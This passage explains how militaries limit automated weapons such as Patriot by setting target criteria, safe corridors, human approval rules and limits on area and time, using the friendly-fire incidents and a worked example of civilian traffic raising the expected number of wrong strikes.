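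Militaries can tighten a system's limits to suit the place where they use it. The British inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Tighter criteria might miss a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret, and a corridor protects only aircraft that stay inside it. After the second shooting, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot. There were no more friendly-fire incidents, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for such approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat.

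Limits on area and time depend on a forecast of who will be there. In the earlier example, the one-hour search of two square kilometres had an expected 0.1 wrong strikes. If people fleeing a nearby town make civilian traffic 20 times as heavy, the expected number rises to two, even though the weapon stays inside its area, stops on time and attacks only the permitted type of target.
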